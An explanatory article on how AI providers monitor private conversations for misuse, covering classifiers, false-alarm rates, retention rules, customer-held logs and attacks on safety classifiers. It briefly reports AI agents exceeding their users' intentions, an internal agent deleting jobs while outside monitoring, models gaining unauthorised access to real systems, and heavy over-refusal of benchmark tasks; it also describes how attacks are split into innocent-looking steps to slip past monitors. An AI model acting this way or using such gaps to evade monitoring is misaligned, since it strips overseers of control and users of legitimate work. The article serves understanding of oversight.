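# AI safety monitoring of private data: who oversees the monitor

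## Why safety monitors need to read private text

AI safety monitoring means reading what people send to an AI system, what the system answers and what it does, to detect misuse by people or misbehaviour by the system. Software does most of the reading and people do some of it. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, monitor for fraud, cyberattacks and attempts to develop biological weapons. They also monitor AI agents, models that carry out tasks through tools such as email and web browsers, because agents sometimes go beyond what their users asked for.

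The text that a safety monitor reads can also contain health information, legal strategies, source code and details of unreleased products. Whoever runs the monitor could leak this text or use the monitor to look for things unrelated to safety. Proposals for dealing with these risks range from rules about who may open a stored conversation to hardware and mathematical methods meant to hide the text from the company that processes it.

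### The parties and what each can see

Suppose a bank gives its staff an assistant that runs on an AI company's model. The employee who types a question is the user. The bank is the customer, the organisation that sends its own or its users' data to the AI company. The AI company is the provider, which runs the model and answers requests. Someone who uses a chatbot at home deals directly with the provider.

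Users can see their own conversations. A bank can see its employees' conversations if it keeps a record of them, and it has obligations about who else may see them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many regulated firms must follow strict rules on who may see privileged legal papers, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and want their own cleared staff to do any reviewing.

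The provider receives every request in full because its computers have to work out the answer. What it keeps afterwards depends on the customer's terms. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to store prompts and responses after processing a request. ZDR is an arrangement for business customers, and even it has an exception. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images flagged as such for manual review whatever the customer's terms.

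A safety monitor may be software, a person or both. Usually software reads everything and a person reviews the small part it flags. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared the published policies and screens of five consumer chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek) and found that every provider reserves the right to have people read conversations. Only Gemini warned users of this in the chat interface, and users typically could not tell who might see their text or under what safeguards. These public documents show what the companies allow themselves to do, but not how often anyone actually reads a chat.

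Outside auditors check the provider rather than its users. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. To tell whether a monitor works, an auditor may also need to read some of the private text it processes.

### How a classifier reads a conversation

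The software in a safety monitor is usually a classifier, a model that assigns a text to a category such as harmful or harmless. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build one. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and the classifier learns what the unsafe ones have in common. Its training doesn't include the rules the labellers followed, so the company has to gather new examples and retrain it to change what it detects.

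The newer kind takes a written policy and the text to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Anyone who runs it can change what it looks for by changing the policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard for other developers to download, and suggested that a gaming forum could use it to find posts about cheating, or a shop to find fake reviews. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, and that reasoning about every message takes a lot of computing power. In domains such as biology, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes only what they flag to the slower model. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some of its launches.

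Many monitors return a score instead of a yes or no. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe a monitor by which part of the conversation it reads, when it judges that text, and how it turns the text into a suspicion score, which ranged from 1 to 10 in their tests. The monitor raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more innocent people, so the operator sets it according to how many false alarms its reviewers can handle.

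Because misuse is rare, most of the private conversations a monitor flags can be harmless. In a hypothetical set of a million conversations, 100 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 harmful conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones. If people review every flag, more than 99% of the conversations they read will come from users who did nothing wrong.

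### Why ordinary encryption does not help

Encryption turns readable text, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which can't be read without a secret string of data called a key. OpenAI, like other large providers, encrypts content in transit across the network, which protects it from eavesdroppers, and at rest in storage, which protects it from someone who steals a disk. The provider can still read the content, because it decrypts each request to answer it and normally holds the keys to whatever it stores.

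Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption to keep text from the company that carries it. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* defines this as a system in which only the sender and the intended recipients can read a message. With a chatbot, though, the company is the recipient, so this encryption doesn't hide the text from it, and it needs the text to produce a reply. Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025) raised this difficulty when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company was serious about encrypting some chats but had no timeline.

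A customer-managed key, which the customer controls and can withdraw, improves on this for stored text because the provider can no longer open old conversations on its own. But the model still needs plaintext to compute an answer, and so does an ordinary classifier. Avoiding that requires special hardware or cryptography.

The provider's machines handle readable text for at least a moment, and a classifier that reads it then and keeps nothing adds little exposure. If such a classifier were enough to catch serious misuse, monitoring would conflict much less with privacy.

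### What a single message does not show

In August 2026, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of why checking each conversation separately can fail. As Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported it, somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Each question looks like ordinary research, and security staff and students often ask such things. But if you read the questions together, Houze said in remarks carried by The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, "you might detect that somebody is actually attempting a cyber attack".

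Even within a single conversation, it is hard to flag harm at the right time. Pramod and colleagues describe a simulated agent that drafts a deceptive email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails stolen passwords to an attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would have stopped work that was still innocent, and a flag at message 71 would have come too late. Their better monitors, which could read the conversation so far, were good at telling conversations where harm builds up piece by piece from harmless ones, scoring 0.95 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But every monitor they tested was poor at timing its first flag.

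A monitor that keeps no record of past conversations cannot connect evidence spread across them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its coding agent against about thirty targets, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked innocent. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic identified the operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a simpler pattern, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Anthropic also argues that the theft of a customer's credentials is hard to spot without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

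Both companies have commercial reasons to present their own systems as necessary, so independent measurements are useful. Brown and colleagues, at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and runs a language model only when a group has accumulated enough weak signs of misuse. They hid simulated attack campaigns among 100 times as many harmless conversations. With both monitors set to refuse 1.47% of the harmless conversations, theirs caught 65.8% of the campaigns, and the best version of a monitor that saw one context at a time caught 55%. Theirs also tended to catch campaigns earlier. The gain was modest and shrank as harmless traffic grew, and real services have far more harmless traffic than the simulation did. A 1.47% false alarm rate also means wrongly refusing about 400 of every 27,200 harmless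 conversations.

A provider may not need to keep everything. Pramod and colleagues cite work by Arike and colleagues in which monitors often did better when they saw less. They also cite work by Hills and colleagues in which extra history alone did not expose an agent that spread a hidden task over many steps, but a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught it. Such a record could in principle be much smaller than the full text. However, *Magnet* (2026), a study of misuse that builds up over many sessions, found that simple ways of compressing a user's history tended to lose the relevant signal. It recommends tracking what a user has enabled the system to produce over time, which is still a record about a person.

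There is therefore a strong case for keeping some record between sessions, but how much to keep, for how long, and who should hold it are still open questions. Anthropic at first required 30 days of storage for its most capable models. It has since announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and OpenAI has announced Private Safety Processing. Both systems can leave the stored text with the customer.

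### Confidential text and an honest overseer

People who object to monitoring often conflate two worries. One is about confidentiality, that the overseer or someone who breaks into its systems will read their text. The other is about honesty, that the overseer will look for more than it claims to, or use the result in ways it didn't promise. Addressing one worry doesn't necessarily address the other.

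A provider could misuse a safety monitor even if its staff could not open any conversation and it received only safety signals, which are limited results such as an alert's category and severity. If someone replaced the written policy "flag requests for help in making a biological weapon" with "flag messages that reveal support for the opposition party", the provider would get a list of accounts flagged for their political opinions without reading any messages. Zero data retention (ZDR) would prevent a search through last month's messages, but it would not prevent this misuse, since a classifier can apply the new policy to each message as it passes.

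If a provider holds readable text, a burglar or a court can get at it, even if the provider is honest, publishes its detection rules, follows them exactly and punishes staff who pry. In May 2025 a federal court ordered OpenAI to retain the contents of temporary and deleted chats, as Axios reported, although the company normally kept temporary chats for no more than 30 days.

Safeguards tend to address either improper reading by employees or changes in what the classifier looks for. Anthropic, for example, records every human access to retained conversations in a log that reviewers cannot alter. This helps expose employees who read conversations they shouldn't, but the log doesn't record changes to the classifier. Keeping conversations private from employees can also make the classifier's mistakes harder to find. If nobody at the provider can read a flagged conversation, nobody there can see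 that the flag was a mistake, and the user or customer has to give up some privacy to prove it.

In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, disputes the common view that safety and privacy trade off, and argues that technical guarantees can serve both better than policy alone. Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates make it harder to verify that a monitor is honest, because a customer who has checked its code and rules today knows little about the version that replaces it next week.

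### Six questions for comparing arrangements

Large US banks had similar concerns when they negotiated with Anthropic. Scott DePasquale heads the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the biggest banks. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, he says the banks wanted to settle who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a human may look. Those questions mostly concern confidentiality. A fuller comparison must also cover who decides what the monitor looks for and who can verify the answers.

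1. Who stores the text? It may be the provider, the customer, the user's own device or nobody, and the length of storage matters as much as the place.
2. Who holds the keys? Whoever has them can read the stored copy, whichever company owns the disks.
3. Who writes the detection rules? It also matters whether the people under monitoring can see the rules, and whether anyone can change them without notice.
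4. What leaves the system? A monitor might release whole conversations, short extracts, or only a category and a severity. Even a bare category can be sensitive if the rule behind it is.
5. Who reviews a flag? A reviewer at the provider sees private text, while one at the customer may be judging their own colleagues. With no reviewer at all, a false alarm stands until somebody appeals.
6. Who can check all this? The customer may have only the provider's word, or an outside auditor may have inspected the system, or the hardware may supply signed evidence of which code is running.

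## Monitoring by a provider that keeps the text

In the most common arrangement, the provider itself stores the text, runs software that flags some of it, lets a few employees read the flagged part, acts against accounts that broke its rules, and deletes the text after a set time. Anthropic's consumer plans already worked this way before June 2026, when the company extended storage to business customers that had zero data retention (ZDR).

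### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept all inputs and outputs for 30 days when customers use its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. The rule first covered Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model with extra safeguards. By November 2026, it covered six models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models* (2026). It applies wherever customers use them, including on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

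Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to switch storage on or stay with older models. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), advice to corporate clients from the research firm Forrester, warned that the rule overrode ZDR agreements customers had already negotiated and allowed no opt-out.

Anthropic's main reason for keeping the text was the need to connect evidence across many requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the company's 186-page report, adds that Anthropic caught several attacks made through customers' stolen accounts or keys only by connecting requests. Stored text also helps the company detect new methods of evading its safeguards and reduce false alarms, as Forrester noted.

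One of Anthropic's own mistakes is better evidence for storage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 until April 2026, the company did not screen contractors' chats with the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. About 50,000 people, who gave feedback on the models through outside vendors, had unfiltered access. Anthropic could run a classifier over the chats afterwards only because it had kept transcripts. According to ai.rud.is, that classifier flagged 62 transcripts outside deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. However, a 30-day store would have preserved only the last of the eleven months.

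### From a flag to a ban

Automated systems assess the stored text, which no employee can read by default. Only a small set of approved reviewers can open a conversation, and only through what Anthropic calls a controlled access path, for example after the automated systems flag it for potential harm. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter or suppress. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get audit logs.

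Amazon Bedrock is a cloud service that offers models from several companies. For some of these models, according to AWS's *Data retention*, Amazon's staff review the text and the model's maker never receives it. For Fable 5, however, the only setting AWS lists is sharing data with the model's maker, although Anthropic says the stored text stays in Amazon's cloud. Customers therefore need to ask who may read the text as well as where it is stored.

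When Anthropic finds a violation, it can warn the user, or suspend or ban the account. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a day, far more than a small team could review by hand, so most of the bans are presumably automated. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services.

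The system deletes the text automatically after 30 days, unless the software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged text for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A false alarm can therefore expose an innocent conversation to a reviewer and keep it in storage much longer.

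### Why reviewers mostly read innocent conversations

A far more accurate monitor than the one in the earlier example has the same problem if misuse is rarer. Suppose that only 10 conversations in a million are harmful, and that a monitor catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag about 10 harmful conversations and 1,000 innocent ones, so a reviewer who reads every flagged conversation will read roughly 100 innocent ones for each harmful one.

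The general formula explains why a better catch rate hardly helps. If *p* is the share of conversations that are harmful, *t* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here *p* is 0.00001 and *f* is 0.001, so about 1% of flags are correct. Raising *t* from 99% to 100% would add a tenth of a correct flag per million conversations. For half of the flags to be correct, *f* would have to fall by a factor of 100, to about one innocent conversation flagged in every 100,000.

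Providers can put a second automated check between the first flag and the reviewer. If it forwarded 90% of the harmful conversations and 5% of the innocent ones, the reviewer in this example would receive about 9 harmful conversations and 50 innocent ones. The second check would miss one more harmful conversation, and most of what the reviewer read would still be innocent. Anthropic uses such a check on its own internal traffic, and ai.rud.is reports that it leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read.

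False alarms also affect some professions more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and treated science questions as cybersecurity or biology risks. Anthropic says that the model's safeguards redirect requests to an older model in under 5% of sessions overall. These safeguards block requests and don't necessarily send anything to a human reviewer, but a monitor that looks for the same subjects would probably flag many biologists and security staff too.

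Appeals give some idea of how often real enforcement goes wrong. In the first half of 2026, banned users made 398,000 appeals and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of the number appealed. In the previous six months, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3%. These percentages don't measure how many bans were mistaken overall, because the appeals in the first half of 2026 amounted to only about 3% of the bans and Anthropic judged them itself.

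### Studying usage through summaries

A provider can also learn about misuse without having people read individual conversations. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a system that uses its Claude models to summarise conversations and then groups similar ones. A model titles and describes each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that contain too few people, and a final automated check looks for descriptions that might identify someone. Analysts can then see what a large group of people is asking for without reading what each person wrote.

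Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines. Each conversation looked acceptable by itself, but the pattern they shared revealed the network. Anthropic also used Clio to identify subjects on which its classifiers flagged too much or too little. Enforcement requires tracing a group of conversations back to the accounts behind them. Anthropic allows this for safety work and restricts it to a small number of authorised staff.

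Clio reduces how much of the stored text people read, but a model still reads it. Its privacy protections rely on instructions and minimum group sizes, which set no mathematical limit on what a summary might reveal. Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. In 2025 Google researchers published Urania, a similar system with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can change the published result. This limit suits research on broad trends better than the search for a particular attacker, because it hides the attacker's few conversations.

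### What customers objected to

In March 2026, Anthropic's product counsel Mengyi Xu called the tension between safety and user privacy one of the "hardest questions" the company faces daily, according to *Counsel for Anthropic, OpenAI flag privacy tradeoffs in AI safety* (Whitford, 2026). In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the 30-day rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and said it could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow.

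By then customers had reacted. The day after Fable 5 came out, Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) cited a report by The Verge that Microsoft had restricted employees' use of the model while its lawyers evaluated the new terms. Many other businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

When a company adds a vendor that stores its data, it may have to notify all its customers and update its contracts, as Anthropic later acknowledged. The Next Web pointed out that storage by the provider is also hard to approve under the EU's data protection law and the separate rules on health and financial records. These difficulties arise even if no employee of the provider opens a conversation.

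The ARC Prize Foundation tests AI models on puzzles that it keeps private so that developers can't train their models on the answers. It requires a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement from every provider whose models it tests. Under the new rule, Fable 5's developer would have held a copy of the questions used to test the model. The foundation declined to run its verified tests but said it would post results if it could test without handing over the questions.

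Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* (2026) included endorsements of the rule from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. Within months, Databricks was reportedly testing OpenAI's alternative, and Stripe was praising Anthropic's plan to let customers hold the logs themselves. By then, Anthropic had changed course and offered eligible customers zero data retention until that system was ready.

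### How stored text gets out

People with legitimate access to part of a company's systems can exceed it. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had judged too dangerous to release. ai.rud.is reports that they could access Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, and that Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors saw no customer data, so the incident is only indirect evidence about the safety of stored conversations, but it shows that a company's access limits can fail at an outside supplier.

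A careless configuration can expose stored chats to everyone. In January 2025 the security firm Wiz found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet, with no password required. It held more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat history. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. Encryption and access rules are supposed to prevent this, but deleting the text, or never storing it, protects users even when those measures fail.

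Courts can also obtain stored text, and they can suspend the deletion periods that would otherwise limit what they obtain. In May 2025, a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. The obligation ended in September 2025. OpenAI said the order did not affect ZDR customers because it never had their data.

The publishers also wanted to read some of the chats. In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. A protective order restricts what the publishers' lawyers can do with the chats. Removing names and addresses also helps, but people often describe their lives in enough detail for a reader to recognise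 them. Governments and police also ask AI companies for data, and Anthropic notes that these requests can cover the content of conversations.

### What a trained classifier can reveal

Deleting a conversation doesn't remove what a classifier has already learned from it. Under an archived privacy policy, Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its detection of violations, including through training. Anthropic says it never trains on business customers' data without their explicit permission.

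*Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (Hughes, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could work out which conversations a classifier was trained on, an attack known as membership inference. The attack can be harmful even if it recovers no new text. For example, an attacker who learns that someone's conversation was among the distress examples used to train a mental-health classifier has learned something about that person.

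The team trained pairs of classifiers on separate parts of the same data, so it knew which conversations were in each one's training data. It attacked one classifier and used the other for comparison. If the first was much more confident than the second about a conversation, the first had probably memorised it. The signal was strongest for borderline conversations, because a classifier is unlikely to be confident about them unless it has memorised them. The experiments used four language models and five public datasets, which covered toxic messages, attempts to get around safeguards, and conversations with people in distress.

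The attack identified 19% of the conversations labelled as distress in the training data of a classifier that detects users who may need emotional support, at a false alarm rate of 5%. This was 3.5 times as many as the best existing methods found. The attack became stronger when the team duplicated training examples, which developers may do when they have too few. It then scored 0.955, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

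This attacker needs a copy of the conversation and the classifier's numerical confidence. A chatbot that only answers or refuses reveals less, and Hughes and colleagues did not attack a deployed product. If only one in 100 candidate conversations had been in the training data, an attack that detected 19% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would be right about one in 27 of the conversations it flagged. The result matters most when an attacker already suspects a particular person.

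Developers have some simple defences against the attack. Adding a little random noise to the classifier's scores lowered the attack's success by 2 to 5 percentage points and reduced accuracy by less than one point. More noise gave more protection, though the amount needed varied between models. Paraphrasing scarce examples instead of duplicating them also weakened the attack, and it improved accuracy. Removing unusual-looking examples before training is unlikely to help, because the vulnerable conversations did not look different from the others.

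### What access logs prove to an outsider

The access log can deter or expose a reviewer who looks up a former partner's conversations, but only if a supervisor checks it. People outside the company have to trust that the supervisor does. Customers with their own audit logs can do some checking, but ordinary users can't. Anthropic's promise covers what reviewers can do to the log, but not whether the engineers who run the logging system could change it.

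A log that nobody can alter can still be incomplete. During the eleven months when contractors' chats ran without biological classifiers, the setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of their flags. In another incident that ai.rud.is describes, an AI agent inside Anthropic deleted a large number of computing jobs while working outside automated monitoring. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Neither case involved employees reading customers' chats, but both show that a company may not discover a gap in its records until something else has gone wrong.

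The rules that a log is meant to enforce can also change. When the 30-day rule began, Anthropic said employees could read a conversation only if its systems had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. It also said the reviewers' tools prevented copying and downloading. In later wording, Anthropic gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when review can occur, and it no longer mentions the limits on copying and downloading or a technical white paper on the threats to retained data and the privacy controls.

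The exception to deletion also became broader. At first Anthropic kept text beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation, and later if the automated systems had flagged it. In the illustrative example above, the later wording would allow the company to keep about 1,000 innocent conversations past the deadline, whether or not anyone investigated them. Anthropic still uses the older condition in its list of covered models, where it also promises to keep text for "at least" 30 days. The edits don't prove that Anthropic changed what its staff do, but a reviewer could do something the original wording prohibited and still comply with the later wording, and the access log would show nothing wrong.

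Published rules have some force because customers can complain, sue or leave if they learn that a company broke them, but finding out is difficult. US congressman Greg Casar raised the same problem about a different set of records after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Anthropic assured Casar that its normal safeguards would have prevented the behaviour. His office replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs.

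To check reviewers' conduct, an outside auditor would need to compare the complete access log with a separate count of flags. Any access without a matching flag or customer request would need an explanation. The auditor would also need evidence that nobody could reach the text without being logged. The log can't provide that evidence, and special hardware can provide only part of it.

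## Monitoring text stored by the customer

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted an arrangement in which the customer stores the text and the provider's software checks it for misuse. The software produces a safety signal, and the provider's staff don't need to read the conversation. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August and began rolling it out on 22 September. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September as a replacement for its 30-day rule. The first customers received it on 23 November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026).

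Only businesses can use these systems, and they have to qualify. OpenAI must approve each customer for zero data retention (ZDR), and filling in the sign-up form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page doesn't guarantee access.

In August, Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold only the alert. About a week later, Anthropic announced much the same arrangement as OpenAI's. Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, described it in a statement carried by Help Net Security: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

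### A flagged request at OpenAI

Suppose an engineer at a bank asks an OpenAI model about security flaws in a supplier's software. The model answers, and classifiers judge the request in isolation, as they already did for zero data retention (ZDR) customers. Most requests go no further. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, summarises OpenAI's implementation guide and explains that the system saves a request only if a classifier refers it or a sampling rule selects it.

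The system encrypts the saved prompt and response and writes them to the bank's own storage on Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, where they expire after 30 days. The bank must configure its storage so that nothing deletes them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a note of where each record is, but no copy of the text.

A few days later, the engineer asks what the supplier's security tools can detect. Automated systems can now analyze this question together with the earlier one. If they find a risk, OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff cannot open the conversation. The bank receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems. If the bank thinks the alert is wrong, it can choose to send OpenAI the relevant text.

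OpenAI's exception to ZDR for images that may show child sexual abuse also applies here. OpenAI scans images and files when a customer submits them, and any false alarm sends a private image to a reviewer. This could matter to a children's hospital that uses the service for clinical photographs.

### A flagged request at Anthropic

Suppose a thief steals the bank's access key for Claude and uses it to attack other companies. Each request may look like ordinary security work. Anthropic's classifiers screen the requests one at a time, and the system sends prompts and responses to the bank's cloud storage. Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls this material Sealed Safety Data.

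Automated systems then look for patterns in a rolling window of the bank's traffic. Anthropic says these include attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the systems can also catch an AI agent that goes beyond its user's intentions, for example by breaking into an internal database.

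When the systems detect a threat, they create an alert called a Safety Case. The bank's security team can collect the alert from the bank's storage or through Anthropic's programming interface, and add it to the software where the team already gathers security alerts. The alert contains no prompts or responses, so the team has to open the stored conversations itself to learn what happened.

Pogorelec gives a recent example from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

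Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A customer that wants no Anthropic employee to read its text needs fully automated review as well as its own storage. Anthropic doesn't charge for these options, but customers pay their cloud company to store and move the data.

### Comparing the two systems

| | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
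|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text? | The customer, for 30 days, but only requests that a classifier or sampling rule selects. OpenAI also offers storage on its own systems | The customer, for 30 days |
| Who holds the keys? | The customer, with customer-managed keys on | The customer, if it chooses to |
| Who runs detection? | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud company on Amazon Bedrock and Google's own Claude service |
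| What does the provider learn? | Category and severity | Anthropic's announcement mentions alerts only to the customer |
| Who reviews a flag? | The customer, except for possible child abuse images | The customer, with fully automated review on |
| How does an appeal work? | The customer can share text with OpenAI | The announcement describes no procedure |
| Who can check the system? | The customer can check its storage and its key log | The same |

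OpenAI stores only selected requests, which leaves less text to steal, but the system may miss an attack made up of innocent-looking steps. Suppose an attack consists of 20 requests, no classifier finds any of them suspicious, and the system saves a random 1% of all requests. The chance that it saves none of the 20 is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. With a 10% sample, the chance falls to about 12%, but the system would save only two of the 20 on average. These sampling rates are hypothetical, and classifiers that refer requests on weak suspicion would make the system more likely to save part of the attack.

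Anthropic's approach avoids this problem if customers must keep their prompts and responses for the full 30 days, as Europa Press reports. Customers would also have much more sensitive text to protect.

On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own version of the Claude service, the cloud company runs the monitor and the data never leaves that company's environment. Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft's equivalent was still to come when the public beta began. A bank that uses Bedrock may therefore depend on Amazon to run the model, operate the monitor and host the storage, though the bank controls the settings of its storage account. Many banks already trust a cloud company with their most sensitive records, so they may find this easier to accept than giving the data to a new company.

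### What a customer-managed key does

A customer-managed key lets the customer give the provider's software permission to read the text and later withdraw that permission. Until the customer does so, the provider's software can still read the text.

For its business products, OpenAI generates a data key to encrypt the text, and the customer's own key service holds a master key that protects the data key. Anyone who wants to read the text must first unlock the data key with the master key. Convective reports that in PSP, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt a record when customer-managed keys are on.

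Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* explains how to set up its general key feature on Amazon's cloud. The customer writes a policy that allows a named Anthropic account to encrypt and decrypt data with the key, but only for that customer's organisation. The customer's audit log then shows Anthropic's calls to the key. A bank could check the log for calls at unexpected times or in unexpected numbers, but the log would not show what Anthropic's software did with the text after decrypting it.

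Withdrawing the key later also has limits. At Anthropic, a customer's key covers only text that the system writes after the customer attaches the key, so older text stays under Anthropic's own key. OpenAI explains that old data remains readable after routine replacement of a master key. A customer that loses its key altogether loses its data. OpenAI cannot recover a ChatGPT workspace in that case, and the customer has to create a new one.

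### Whether this counts as zero retention

Both companies describe the arrangement as compatible with ZDR. This is fair if the promise covers only what the provider stores. Anthropic says openly that "not stored" under EFS means not stored by Anthropic. But many customers probably understood zero retention to mean the text would disappear. It now stays in the customer's storage for up to 30 days, where the provider's software can read it.

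A hacker who breaks into the bank's cloud account could now find conversations that would not have been stored under the older arrangement, and a court could order the bank to produce them. The added risk is small for a bank that already logs everything its employees type, and larger for one that relied on ZDR to avoid creating such records. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* also raised the question of whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs held by its customers. Neither company had addressed this by early September.

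Some text can also stay with the provider, because EFS doesn't cover every feature of Claude. If a developer at the bank uploads a file through Anthropic's file service, Anthropic keeps the file until somebody deletes it or it expires. When Claude runs code for the developer, Anthropic can keep data from that session for up to 30 days. Anthropic blocks some uncovered features under EFS, including batch processing and its hosted agents, but warns customers not to rely on EFS to block the others. OpenAI has similar exceptions. A bank that wants full protection has to check which features its developers use.

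The rule for flagged text is less clear. Anthropic's two-year exception for flagged conversations applies "even with ZDR or HIPAA arrangements in place" (HIPAA is the US law on health privacy), but Anthropic doesn't specify there whether this includes EFS. Pogorelec, citing Anthropic's technical article, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the text reaches the customer's storage. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the exception doesn't cover EFS, and a customer would be wise to settle this in its contract.

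OpenAI's terms also allow it to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer by giving written notice that some models no longer qualify. It may then keep the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own systems, an arrangement called Private Retention with Private Safety Processing. OpenAI excludes these logs from human review unless the law requires such review. If OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead impose Safety Retention, which allows its staff to read text that classifiers have flagged.

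It is unclear how the legal exception for Private Retention would work. In August, OpenAI said that customers would control the keys to text on its systems and that its staff would have no copy. If so, OpenAI could not review the text without the customer's help, even under a court order. Customers choosing this option need to know whether OpenAI would ask for that help or has another way to open the logs in some cases.

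### What the customer has to take on trust

In early September, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained how its software would read text that its employees could not. The DeepLearning.AI article pointed out that a company can promise that its employees can't see the text without promising that its systems can't. OpenAI has since published its guide and a technical white paper, and Anthropic has published a technical article. The accounts by Convective and Pogorelec make it much clearer where the text goes and what an alert contains.

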